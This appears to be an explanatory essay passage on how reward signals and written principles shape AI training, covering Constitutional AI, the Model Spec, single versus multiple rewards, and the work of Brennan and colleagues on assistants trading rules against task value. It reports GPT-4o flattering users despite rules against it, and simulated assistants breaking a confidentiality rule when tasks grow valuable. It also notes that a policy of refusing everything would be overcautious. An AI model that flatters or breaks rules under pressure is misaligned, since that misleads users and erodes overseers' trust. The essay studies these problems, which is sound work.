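Written principles can replace some of the raters' choices. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe one such method, Constitutional AI. People write the principles, a language model uses them to revise and judge answers, and its judgements are used to train a preference model that supplies the reward. Anyone who sees the principles can object to them, which is harder with thousands of unexplained choices.

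The process still ends in one number. Suppose a grader gives one point for each of ten criteria. A flattering answer that meets every criterion except mentioning a fatal flaw in a business plan gets 9, and an honest answer that loses two points for its tone gets 8. The flattering answer scores higher even though every criterion is sensible. Keeping the ten marks would at least let a developer see why.

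Spizzirri argues that an instruction to be helpful and harmless does not resolve the conflict between the two. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, goes further by ranking conflicting instructions, so a rule of conduct can take precedence over a user's request. Spizzirri would still object that any fixed document becomes outdated as AI changes the world. For instance, before people used AI widely, nobody had to ask whether a chatbot's clear explanation of its reasoning was also accurate.

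GPT-4o flattered users even though the Spec had a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025). Because the Spec was public, Adler could say that the flattery broke the company's own rules and that objecting to it wasn't just a matter of taste. But nobody could have predicted the flattery from the Spec. A priority order describes the behaviour a company intends, while the trained model's behaviour also depends on the reward signals, their weights and the data. OpenAI acknowledged that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests.

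### Is a single reward enough?

Researchers also disagree about whether one reward, even a perfectly designed one, could ever be enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. AlphaZero learned new Go strategies from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards could lead to general intelligence, even a point for each round pebble collected.

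*Scalar reward is not enough*, the 2022 reply led by Peter Vamplew, compares the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. It also argues that animals have many drives whose relative importance changes, since food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a thirsty one. Silver and colleagues could answer that evolution produced all these drives by selecting for reproduction alone. Vamplew's group accepts that a machine might develop several internal rewards in a similar way, but thinks building them in is more practical.

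The two papers are partly about different questions, so Silver and colleagues could be right about how abilities arise while their critics are right about how to specify a machine's goals. If almost any reward can produce intelligence, a system's intelligence is no evidence that its reward includes what people value.

A single reward need not be a weighted sum, a distinction also missing from the dispute. In the town example, no weights on homes and park make plan B win, but a council could give B 6 points and A and C 5 each. A reward model can do something similar because it can learn any pattern of scores. The critics' point about missed options on the frontier therefore applies to weighted sums, but not to all single rewards.

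Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove exactly when one reward can represent a goal. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. One reward is enough if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, people prefer one or are indifferent. Values without an exchange rate can break this condition.
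- **Transitivity:** anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change the preference. Someone who would rather toss a coin between two equally sick patients than simply give the liver to either of them breaks this condition.
- **Continuity:** if B is between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
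- **Temporal indifference:** preferences about the future fit a consistent discount at each step, so the reward can depend on the latest step alone.

Preferences that treat an outcome as infinitely bad violate continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that such preferences need a reward in two parts, with safety compared first and the second part used only to break ties. This fits the idea that safety must never be traded away. But if refusing a request is always safer than answering it, even by one chance in a billion, the best policy is to refuse everything. Most people probably don't want that from a chatbot, so for ordinary risks they are willing to trade some safety for useful answers.

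*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that some tasks can't be expressed even with several rewards. The practical arguments for separate rewards don't depend on these proofs. In one example from *Scalar reward is not enough*, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. With separate objectives, the system could detect that it had no information about which trade-off people wanted, and hand control to a person or shut down.

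### Fixed weights cannot rule out an action

Brennan and colleagues study what fixed weights do when a task conflicts with a rule. Suppose an assistant receives a request for a confidential document, and can either share it (the task) or withhold it (the rule). Let u_T be how much the task is worth in this situation and u_C how much the rule is worth. The assistant chooses at random, and shares the document with probability

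1 / (1 + e^−(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)),

where the weights θ_T and θ_C are the same in every situation. If θ_T is above zero, this probability rises towards 1 as the task becomes more valuable, even if people never want the document shared. The next table uses the best weights that Brennan and colleagues found for a simulated environment, 2.18 and 2.98, with the rule worth 2.5.

| Value of the task (u_T) | Chance that the assistant breaks the rule |
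|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 6 | 99.6% |

Raising θ_C only moves the point at which the assistant gives way. Setting θ_T to zero removes the effect of urgency, but then the assistant shares a document at most half the time, even when people almost always want it to.

The result assumes two actions, a random choice based on the scores, finite weights that never change, and no ceiling on what a task can be worth. An assistant that always took the higher-scoring action would keep the rule until the task was worth about 3.4, and then break it every time. Brennan and colleagues say the result doesn't cover all single rewards, because a real reward model can treat one situation very differently from another. One part does extend to standard RLHF, where training can make a possible answer very rare but not impossible. In the formula for the trained model, any finite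 reward multiplies the answer's starting probability by a number above zero.

As an alternative, Brennan and colleagues let the assistant count how often people reward each action in each situation, and choose actions in roughly those proportions. After about 139 cases in which people never rewarded sharing, the chance of sharing was about 0.7 per cent, however urgent the request. But 21 more rounds of training per situation, with rewards only for finished tasks, raised it to 13 per cent. Only a built-in prohibition brings the chance to exactly zero, and the prohibition can't adapt if it turns out to be wrong.

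### Measuring the trade-offs that training produces

Researchers can look for unwanted trade-offs in the comparisons before training a language model on them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a viewer that groups these comparisons by subject and shows which traits raters reward in each group. A developer could use it to check whether raters reward warmth only when users are upset, or also when users ask for a medical fact.

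Movva and colleagues then relabelled the LMArena comparisons that favoured harmful answers. A reward model trained on the relabelled data scored 37 per cent higher for safety on a standard test, with no loss in overall performance. At least in that dataset, much of the apparent conflict between safety and quality came from a small set of votes. To relabel them, someone had to decide that they were wrong, although the users who cast them presumably meant them.

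Training can exaggerate small preferences, so even a model trained on a clean dataset can behave badly. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend testing the trained model directly, by keeping a rule fixed, making the task increasingly valuable, and recording how often the model breaks the rule. They have proposed this experiment for language models but so far have run it only on small neural networks.

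The networks trained by reinforcement learning never broke the rule when the task was worth 3 or less, the range used in training. When it was worth 6, they broke the rule 69 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on whether their training had kept including old examples. Similar networks trained to predict which action people would reward broke it only 8 or 9 per cent of the time. A test limited to the training range would have missed the first group's failures.
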